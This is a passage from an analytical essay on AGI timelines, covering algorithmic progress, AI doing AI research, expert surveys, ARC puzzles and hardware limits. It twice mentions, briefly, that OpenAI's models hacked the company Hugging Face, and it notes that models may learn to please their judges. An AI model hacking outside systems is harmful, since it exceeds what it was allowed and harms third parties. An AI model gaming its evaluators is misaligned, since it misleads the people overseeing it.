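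The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues has weaknesses. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation. They also did not test changes in training data or anything from after 2023, such as reasoning models. MIRI's comparison of two Qwen models suggests that some recent gains work with less compute. The later model, released seven and a half months after the earlier one, did better with about a tenth of the training compute, though it may have learned from a larger model.

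Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. Genewein and colleagues attribute them mostly to many small improvements, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers. If the gains came from many small improvements, a smooth trend is quite likely to continue. But if one large change produced most of the gain, the average rate since 2012 is a poor guide to the next five years, which might bring no such change or two. The transformer was arguably a new paradigm for language models, so a forecaster who projects the historical trend may already be counting on another discovery of that kind, while believing that current methods are enough.

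### When faster research sustains itself

Some forecasters expect algorithms to improve faster than they have in the past because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then do more of the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

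Cunningham and colleagues show that having AI do AI research won't necessarily make progress accelerate, because improvements may become harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if each improvement raises research productivity by more than it raises the work needed for the next one. If each improvement made research 10% more productive but the next took 20% more work, progress would slow down even if AI did all the research.

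They state the condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Efficiency affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. Existing discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with research. The total elasticity is:

E = direct effect + (effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability)

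With a constant number of researchers and a constant amount of compute, progress still accelerates if *E* is above 1. Suppose *E* is 0.8 and efficiency doubles. New improvements then arrive 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast, but each is half as large relative to the new level of efficiency, so the percentage growth rate falls by 13%. If *E* is 1.2, improvements arrive 2.3 times as fast and the growth rate rises by 15%. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, so the argument requires a substantial contribution from AI.

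Even if *E* is below 1, feedback can bring AGI closer as long as the supply of people and compute keeps growing, so forecasters can expect some acceleration without believing in an intelligence explosion. If AI assistance raised the yearly gain in efficiency from 3-fold to 6-fold, a 1,000-fold gain from algorithms alone would take less than four years instead of more than six.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

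To see whether AI now meets the condition, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. Research effort must therefore keep tripling to sustain the pace. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 7 points. For that gain to triple research effort in turn, each point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

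Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% per point. They got this by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview over the 16 points that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that rate, a 7-point gain multiplies research effort by only about 1.8. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but appears to be getting stronger.

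The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Research also needs compute, so it doesn't speed up as much as the staff do. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, surveyed technical workers, who reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

The 15% threshold could also be too high, because it depends on disputed estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 9%. At tenfold a year, it falls to about 7%, and the condition would already hold. But the other numbers may not stay the same. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort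 has produced less progress than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold rises again. Their calculation shows which measurements matter, but it gives only weak evidence about whether AI is above or below the threshold.

### What AI does inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and it reached AL5 on none of the measured work.

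This striking rise is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company has an interest in how capable Claude appears. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The share of tasks Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the staff work. If those tasks used to take 26% of the staff's time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before, the staff work about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks would increase this figure, and the time people spend supervising would reduce it.

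In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI's post on automating research also mentioned that it had paused some training after its models hacked the company Hugging Face (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Such pauses can slow AI research even when the models are capable of speeding it up.

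AI models do well on tests of some specific skills but not others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to solving nearly all of the benchmark fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues report a harder test from the same publication, which compares models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Models also generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

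Open-ended research seems to be harder for AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who had AI attempt four research projects autonomously and found weaknesses in both its judgement about what to pursue and its execution. Si and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. The two results are compatible, because an idea can be rated highly and still fail when someone tries it.

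If AI were already making AI research much faster, capabilities should be rising faster too. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, which they link mainly to reasoning models, which humans invented. Epoch AI's index has since risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, with no second acceleration by September 2026. This counts against claims that AI has already transformed the pace of research. It is much weaker evidence about 2027, because Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research until February 2026, and work done since then takes time to reach a finished model.

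### Bottlenecks

Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run, AI that does everything else instantly can at most double the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this is already happening at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

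The compute needed for experiments may be a more lasting constraint. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers would still have to share the available chips. The usual reply is that better researchers would choose more informative experiments and run them on smaller models. A central disagreement is how far skill can replace compute, which nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it but got inconclusive results. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable improvements show up only at large scale, small experiments will often miss them.

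AI may also improve some algorithms much more than others. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost zero, the total falls by almost half, and further work on that process can save little more. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this sort, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve the other process as well.

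For AGI, it also matters which abilities improve. If AI became superhuman only at research tasks that a program can score, such as making code run faster, the feedback could accelerate while AGI remained far away. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might discover methods that make broad learning much easier, including a form of continual learning. For people who think continual learning is the main thing AI still lacks, such a discovery is probably the most important way AI research by AI could make AGI arrive sooner.

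Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because its trends have not flattened so far, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is weak evidence, because an S-shaped curve, to which a team in the 2022 tournament compared AI progress, also shows no flattening early on.

### What forecasters expect

LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, was about this feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute chose questions that should reveal whether panelists expect AI to cause an explosion in its own capabilities. The median expert's answers suggest that most don't expect one by 2030:

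| Question | Starting point | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems | – | 14% in 2026; 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million in late 2025 | $20 million by the end of 2030; $32 million by the end of 2040 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
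| Share of new hires at top technology companies with at most a year's experience | 7% | Close to 7% through 2040 |

A rise of about 40% in company value per employee over five years is modest if AI is about to do most of those employees' work. Experts also gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each report a valuation of $10 billion or more by the end of 2032. That would be a remarkable change, but it could happen without AI speeding up AI research.

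These questions address the subject indirectly. A company's value could stay flat during a rapid acceleration if competition passed the benefits on to customers, and data centres take years to build however quickly algorithms improve. The programming question is more direct, but its median forecast for 2030 was out of date soon after the survey closed, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Panelists' forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

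A smaller METR study from August 2025 by Cunningham and colleagues asked the question more directly. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark had nine more months of evidence than the METR forecasters, but he was also answering a different question, because an AI system could build its successor without help and without being any faster than people are now.

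## Doubting that current methods are enough

Faster AI research may not be enough to produce AGI if current methods lack something essential, as many researchers think. The most often quoted figure comes from a survey of 475 people for a report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In that survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

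### What the AAAI question leaves open

The question gives no date, so someone who expects a new paradigm in 2028 and someone who thinks AGI will never come could both choose "very unlikely". It also leaves "current AI approaches" undefined. Work on the report ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, as developers were releasing the first reasoning models. Some respondents may have pictured a bigger version of an older chatbot, while others pictured much more reinforcement learning. Finally, "unlikely" covers a range of probabilities, so a respondent who gave scaling a 30% chance could choose it and still take the possibility seriously.

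Academics made up 67% of the sample and corporate researchers 19%, so the survey mostly missed the people who build the largest models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, with slightly over 55% choosing reasoning and 31% choosing embodied AI (AI with a body). The 76% therefore probably describes only the people who chose the AGI questions, not all 475 respondents.

Researchers can doubt that scaling will work and still be confident that AGI will come. In another survey of AI researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) covered, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI.

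Some of the AAAI answers suggest that many respondents thought symbolic AI was missing from current methods. Symbolic AI works with explicit facts and rules, as a chess program or a proof checker does, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques AI would need to reach human-level reasoning, 61.8% of respondents said at least half, including 24.8% who said three quarters or more. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% thought that neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI.

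It is hard to know what "half symbolic" means for an actual system. If a language model writes a program, runs it and uses the result, the neural network chose the program but a conventional computer did the calculation, and there is no agreed way to express that split as a percentage. Only 23.7% of the respondents said that reasoning requires a formal system and solver, so they may mostly have wanted AI to have some way of checking its conclusions. Developers can now provide that by connecting a language model to symbolic tools.

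### Expecting both a breakthrough and early AGI

The results of the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers appear contradictory. According to Playtech, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. Only 19.4% thought current methods were enough, while 26.2% thought they might be.

These percentages represent about 23 respondents who thought AGI existed, 25 who expected it within two years, and 54 who thought a breakthrough was necessary. The first two groups total 48, and all of them could be among the 49 respondents who didn't say a breakthrough was necessary. There may therefore be nobody who thought both that AGI was here or within two years and that it required a breakthrough.

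Adding the 20 people who expected AGI in three to five years makes 68 who expected it within five years or thought it was already here. At least 19 of them must also have thought AGI needed a breakthrough. Some may have expected the breakthrough soon, and others may have thought it had already happened, for example with reasoning models. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. This definition is easier to meet than that of HLMI.

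According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% of respondents thought a breakthrough was necessary for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in many fields. That share was higher than for AGI, so respondents apparently distinguished between the two.

The Cybernews media poll is too small to establish that most researchers hold this view. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, the 52.4% would have a margin of error of almost 10 points either way. We also can't conclude that doubt about current methods fell from 76% to 52% in a year and a half, because the two surveys reached different people and asked different questions. The Cybernews poll does have the advantage of coming after two years of experience with reasoning models.

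### Work that nobody can score quickly

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, interviewed experts about the obstacles between current systems and AI that could automate most intellectual work. Most of the experts think that scaling language models will be enough, but AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* identifies eight limitations, and its summary discusses six.

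The AAAI panel, writing for a community that mostly doubts scaling is enough, arrived at a similar list. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions weak long-term planning, no continual learning, no structured memory of past events, and gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. People on both sides largely agree about what AI does badly but disagree about whether scaling up current methods will fix it.

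One limitation AISI identifies is that reinforcement learning is least suited to work that is hard to verify. A company, for example, can't easily separate the effect of a strategy from everything else that happened, even years later when it knows how the strategy turned out. Taste and intuition are also hard to score. AISI suggests that an AI winning competitions with human judges, such as certain essay prizes, would be a sign of progress.

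Two results from November 2026 illustrate how much difference an automatic check makes. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof originally ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a week, Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of independent technical checks, and the proof passed all the main ones. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper, written with GPT-6 Astra, that proposes a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. Physicists are still debating it, and they have no program that can check whether it describes nature.

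The usual reply is that developers can train models on judgements by people or other models when no program can score the work. This helps, but a model trained that way may learn what pleases the judge instead of what is right. There is some evidence that models' judgement is improving, since Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research, whose value often takes a while to become clear. But AI research is an unusually favourable case because most of its experiments run on a computer.

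### Long tasks and small errors

Many jobs require people to stay on task for days or weeks and correct their own mistakes. When AISI wrote its summary, people still did better than AI on tasks that took more than a few hours. AISI cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks by 2030. AISI proposed tracking this trend, checking whether it holds outside software, and examining the model's written reasoning for deliberate efforts to stay on task.

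The length of tasks AI can complete has since been doubling in less than seven months, which considerably weakens the argument that AI can't handle long tasks, at least for software. But METR counts a model as able to handle tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, a success rate few employers would accept from an employee.

Suppose a model completes 10-hour tasks half the time, and has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour. Its success rate on a task of *t* hours is then 0.5^(t/10). It would complete 20-hour tasks only a quarter of the time, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than about nine minutes. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes can do much better, because most mistakes are no longer fatal. Progress on long tasks may therefore depend mainly on self-correction.

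Reliability is a separate item on AISI's list because current systems make things up and are often confident when they are wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that in 2025, people asked to tell a person from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in five-minute conversations picked the AI as the human 73% of the time, yet leading models would miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry". Models process text as tokens, which usually contain several letters, so counting letters is less straightforward for them than it looks.

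AISI points out that false statements may result from training that rewards confident answers, rather than from a lack of ability. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, a model with a 20% chance of being right still scores better on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing has an expected score of −0.6, so "I don't know" is the better answer. Changing the scoring is ordinary engineering and requires no new paradigm.

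AISI recommends tracking reliability with tests for made-up statements and with problems that need many steps in a row. Reliability had improved by late 2026 but was still a problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks developers must still improve consistency, among other things, before AGI arrives, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

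### Shops, charities and other messy settings

Benchmarks usually give the model a clear task and everything it needs to complete it, whereas people at work have to talk to others, deal with surprises and decide what to do first. AISI's evidence that AI struggles with this comes from two field trials. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. In AI Village, teams of agents pursuing open-ended goals, such as raising money for a charity, have shown surprising weaknesses.

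AISI proposes more such field trials. They reveal failures that a benchmark's designer would not think to test, but they are hard to repeat and their results go out of date quickly. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer Claude models with better business tools had mostly stopped losing money, although people could still talk them into bad deals. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools. This may not matter for a forecast, since an AGI could also use tools.

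OpenAI's models also dealt with an unplanned setting when they hacked Hugging Face in 2026, which was clearly a demanding real-world task. But success at hacking is weak evidence about whether models could run a department, because a hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked and doesn't need anybody's cooperation.

### Learning on the job

Some of AISI's interviewees thought that AGI would be impossible without continual learning. A new employee is usually not much use on the first day but is much better after six months, whereas a language model with fixed parameters has the same underlying knowledge however long it has been doing the job.

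*Continual Learning: The Missing Piece of AGI*, a 2025 blog post, presents continual learning as the main gap. It draws on a definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, who divided human intelligence into the abilities that psychologists measure and compared AI with people on each. They found that AI had made practically no progress on storing long-term memories. The post concludes that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while this ability is missing.

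Simply continuing to train the model doesn't work well, because of what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters hold many skills, so adjusting them to fit new material can damage what the model learned before. Developers avoid this in ordinary training by mixing all kinds of material, but an assistant learning from one customer's work has only that work to train on.

One alternative is to keep the model's parameters fixed and give it more to read. The context window limits how much text the model can take into account at once. An employee who hears and reads 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would take in 72,000 words, or roughly 96,000 tokens, so a million-token window would fill up in ten or eleven working days. The model can instead write notes and look them up later, which saves space but works only if it recorded the right things. Notes also suit facts better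 than skills, since a person can read a great deal about negotiating and still be bad at it.

AISI recommends testing how well models use long contexts and watching for methods that let a model change its own parameters, such as Self-Adapting Language Models, especially when these are used outside the laboratory. In December 2025, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. In April 2026 he still regarded continual learning and memory as unsolved, but by October he expected AGI within two to three years. He evidently thinks that researchers will solve these problems soon, or that partial solutions will be enough.

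Continual learning is probably the strongest item on the list, because it concerns how current systems are built and not just how well they score. It is a reason for forecasters to be very uncertain, but it doesn't support the blog post's claim that predicting AGI is impossible. Companies already retrain their models regularly, and a system that learned from its customers' work every month might learn enough to do most jobs, even if it didn't learn as a person does.

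### Original ideas

Most of AISI's interviewees agreed that AI systems fail to produce original ideas of scientific value. Agents that wrote research papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. This could delay AGI because original ideas are needed for much human work and for the AI research that many forecasters expect AI to take over. AISI suggests tracking how often experiments confirm AI-generated hypotheses and whether leading journals accept papers written by AI.

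By the end of 2026 this doubt was harder to defend in its original form. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't be a copy of an existing one. Inc. Russia also reports that the physicist Nathaniel Craig used GPT-6 Astra to find a new way of describing the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice, a grid of points in space and time. Physicists had tried to do this for more than 50 years. Craig says practical use will need more research.

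However, all three results came from a specialist working with an AI system, and it is unclear which of them contributed the decisive ideas. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had not yet recognised the solution. Mathematicians still have to understand it. A proof of millions of lines can be correct without giving anyone a new concept to use elsewhere, and some people would count only such a concept as an original insight.

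Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% as these results came out. His odds therefore went from even to about 1.9 to 1. If he based the change only on the new results, he thinks they are nearly twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2028 as in one where it doesn't. This seems reasonable for evidence about one of the main missing abilities, although we can learn little from it about the others.

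### The ARC puzzles

The best-known attempt to test for a missing ability is ARC-AGI, which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new.

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* explains that each puzzle gives the system a few examples of coloured squares arranged on a grid. The system has to work out the rule that turns one pattern into another and apply it to a new grid. For example, every enclosed shape might have to turn yellow, or a line might have to continue until it hits an obstacle and then turn. People find many of the puzzles easy. They need some basic notions, such as objects, counting and symmetry, but no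 special knowledge, and memorising large amounts of material doesn't help because each rule is new.

For five years, results on the test seemed to show that scaling alone was not enough. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, although developers had vastly increased training compute. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute to answer. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, have since released two harder versions.

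| Version | What the system has to do | Early score of leading models | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Find the rule behind a few example grids | 0% to 5%, until 2024 | About 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | The same, with several rules that interact or depend on context | About 3% | About 95% |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Explore an unfamiliar game without instructions, discover the goal and reach it | Under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |

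The same model, GPT-6 Astra, got both scores on version 3. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and works the same way for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next. A game takes many moves, and a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to rediscover what it had learned about the game, such as which object it controls.

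The 62.7% figure is better for comparing developers, but 99.9% is arguably a fairer measure of whether AI can do this kind of task at all, because people also remember their thoughts between moves. The 37-point gap is a reason to be careful about inferring a missing ability from a low score, since a large part of the apparent lack came from the software around the model. But the adapter only carries reasoning through a game, so its success doesn't mean that Astra can learn from months of experience.

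Sceptics can reasonably reply that the rising scores may come from training on similar puzzles. Developers know what the puzzles look like and can generate millions more like them. The hidden test uses new rules for the same type of puzzle. If such training explains the gains, solving ARC-AGI puzzles has become another skill that developers produced with data, which is the problem Chollet designed the test to avoid.

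The low starting scores are also partly a result of how ARC Prize chooses its puzzles. It releases a new version after models have mastered most of the old one, and it picks puzzles that current models fail. The time models take to catch up is more informative, and it fell from five years for version 1 to several months for version 3. Designers can apparently still find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, but models soon learn to solve them.

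After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize did not claim that its own result showed AGI had arrived. Passing the puzzles was never meant to be enough to show that a system was general, though failing them had been evidence that it wasn't.

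### LeCun, Chollet, Marcus and Karpathy

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models can ever understand the physical world. Barfield reported LeCun's doubts alongside the AAAI result in a March 2025 article for the news agency AFP. LeCun still held this view in September 2026, when he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn, mainly from video, to predict what will happen in the world and that use those predictions to plan.

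He often supports this by comparing how much data children and language models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each has received about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A small child has thus taken in as much data as a very large model, and nearly all of the child's data concerns the physical world.

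But the number of bytes someone receives is a poor measure of how much they can learn. Most of what the eyes send is nearly identical to what they sent a moment before. Children born blind receive far less data and still grow up intelligent. LeCun's argument is stronger for robots than for office work, so it matters much more for HLMI than for AGI as LEAP defines it, which leaves out physical tasks.

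The AAAI panel makes a related argument in its chapter on embodied AI. Text omits the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and an observer who never acts learns mostly which things occur together, while an agent that acts can test what causes what. Of the respondents who answered on this topic, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. But the panel doesn't consider a body strictly necessary for learning about causes, and an AI agent that runs experiments on a computer also acts and sees the results.

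Chollet has changed his view more than LeCun has. In 2024 he described o3's result as a genuine advance, and in 2025 he shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five. He still thinks pre-training alone would have failed, and he attributes o3's success to its ability to adapt to a new problem while working on it. He expects further progress from combining neural networks with a search for short programs that explain the examples.

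The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are good at problems similar to their training data and unreliable elsewhere. He has long recommended combining them with symbolic AI. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra is AGI. Systems that write programs and check proofs in Lean could count as evidence for or against his view. They use symbolic tools, as he recommended, but they are also language models that developers improved largely through more training. Marcus says these systems support his view. If they do, the combination he thought necessary already exists, and his argument no longer gives much reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

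In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He said agents were not yet good enough to employ like a colleague or an intern, partly because they couldn't remember what people had told them, and that fixing all the problems would take about that long. Agents in 2026 have overcome some of the shortcomings he listed, but not the lack of continual learning.

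Karpathy expects AGI around 2035, earlier than the 2042 date in the latest AI Impacts survey, and Chollet's date is earlier still. They are considered sceptics mainly because people at AI companies expect AGI even sooner. A forecaster who cites their arguments as a reason to expect AGI after 2050 is drawing a conclusion they don't share.

### When a method counts as new

Whether the doubters have been right so far depends on whether reasoning models were a new paradigm. These models could be seen as an ordinary improvement because they contain few new parts. They use the same kind of network as earlier models and still produce one token at a time. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and by 2022 researchers already knew that language models do better when they write out their reasoning. Developers combined these parts and then applied much more compute.

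Another way to judge whether reasoning models are a new paradigm is to ask whether more of the old method could have produced the same result. On the first ARC test, four years of larger models had raised the score by about 5 points, and the first strong reasoning model raised it by more than 70, which suggests a new paradigm. The answer is less clear for many other tasks, where larger models had already been improving steadily and reasoning made them improve faster.

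Researchers who told AAAI that scaling was unlikely to work may therefore have been right about the methods they had in mind, but we can't tell from the survey which methods those were. If they pictured only more pre-training, developers have since added to it, and we can infer little from the 76% about the methods of late 2026. Their doubt still applies in full if they were already including reasoning models.

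The forecast date for AGI depends less on whether a method counts as a new paradigm than on how long the method takes to find. Developing reasoning models didn't noticeably delay progress. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model along with its training method. Both ran on existing kinds of chips. A forecaster could conclude that needing a new paradigm adds only a year or two to the forecast.

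Continual learning suggests that a missing idea can take much longer to find. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989 and still have no general solution, despite decades of work and, in recent years, a strong commercial incentive. The idea behind reasoning models arrived quickly, but this one has been missing for more than 35 years, so history doesn't provide a reliable average waiting time. Considering only reasoning models would be a mistake, because we notice the ideas that worked and tend to forget the ones nobody has found.

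Future surveys could avoid much of the confusion by specifying which methods count as current. They could ask for the probability that a system built only with methods published by the end of 2026, but with 1,000 times as much compute, would meet a stated definition of AGI. Respondents who gave a low probability could then say what they think is missing and how many years it will take to find. The AAAI survey combined these questions into one, so respondents gave a single answer.

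## Hard limits, and new hardware as a way past them

Research may eventually turn up a missing idea, but it cannot remove a hard limit. People who think such a limit stands in the way of AGI say either that chips will stop improving before they are powerful enough, or that no computer, however powerful, could be generally intelligent. New kinds of hardware might overcome a shortage of computing power, but they would not help if computers of every kind lacked something that minds have.

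### Moving data

A chip does arithmetic in small circuits and keeps most of its numbers elsewhere, often on separate memory chips. Charging a wire to send a number along it takes time and energy, and a longer wire takes more of both. Engineers have shrunk the arithmetic circuits so much that fetching a number from separate memory now takes far more energy than multiplying it. *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (2026) calls this delay and energy use the memory wall.

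According to *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023), a chip like NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2020, can multiply and add 195 trillion pairs of 16-bit numbers a second but take in only 10 trillion bits a second, or 625 billion such numbers. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, the chip must use each number it fetches about 300 times. A language model answering one person uses each parameter once per token, which would leave the circuits idle more than 99% of the time. Companies avoid this by answering hundreds of people at once with the same parameters.

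Chip designers can't keep adding fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits, because memory takes up space. On a flat chip, a memory with four times the capacity extends about twice as far. Processors therefore have several caches (stores for numbers they will soon need again), and the larger ones are slower because they are further away.

### Smaller transistors and shorter numbers

For decades, manufacturers shrank transistors and could fit about twice as many on a chip every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Each transistor also used less power as it shrank, so the fuller chip ran no hotter. This second trend, Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* claims that both trends and the growth of memory have "effectively stalled", especially per area of silicon. Lightmatter sells optical hardware, so it has an interest in this conclusion.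 Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, it would have grown about 26-fold between 2018 and 2026.

Some of the recent gains come from using shorter numbers. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Halving the length halves the data the chip has to move and roughly doubles the arithmetic it can do. Developers have found that neural networks still work surprisingly well with shorter numbers, and in February 2026 NVIDIA was promoting a 4-bit format for training "without losing accuracy".

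The gains from using fewer bits per number are nearly exhausted. Going from 16 bits to 4 gives about a fourfold gain, and only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. If the 26-fold growth since 2018 included that fourfold gain, everything else improved by a factor of 6.4, or 1.26 per year. A forecaster who extends the 1.5-fold annual trend through the 2030s is therefore assuming that engineers will find other improvements to replace them.

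### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that new hardware won't get AI past its hard limits. Dettmers is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, best known for his work on storing and training models with fewer bits.

Dettmers starts from the premise that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources, partly because new ideas mostly refine old ones. This fits the scaling law for language models fairly well, since each halving of the avoidable error takes roughly 100 times the compute. But diminishing returns only make progress slower or more expensive, unless AGI needs more resources than anyone can gather, and he doesn't estimate how much it needs.

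Dettmers next argues that better GPUs used to supply this exponential growth but no longer do. He thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that GPUs have improved since then only through features that manufacturers can add once, such as shorter number formats, faster memory and dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. He expects better ways of connecting the chips in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. The 1.5-fold trend counts against his claim about 2018, unless one-off features don't count as improvement. A long trend is often a series of one-off improvements, and an observer in 2018 could also have said that the obvious ones were used up. Still, Dettmers may be right about the next few years. He was confident enough that his own speciality had diminishing returns to leave it in August 2024 and work on coding agents.

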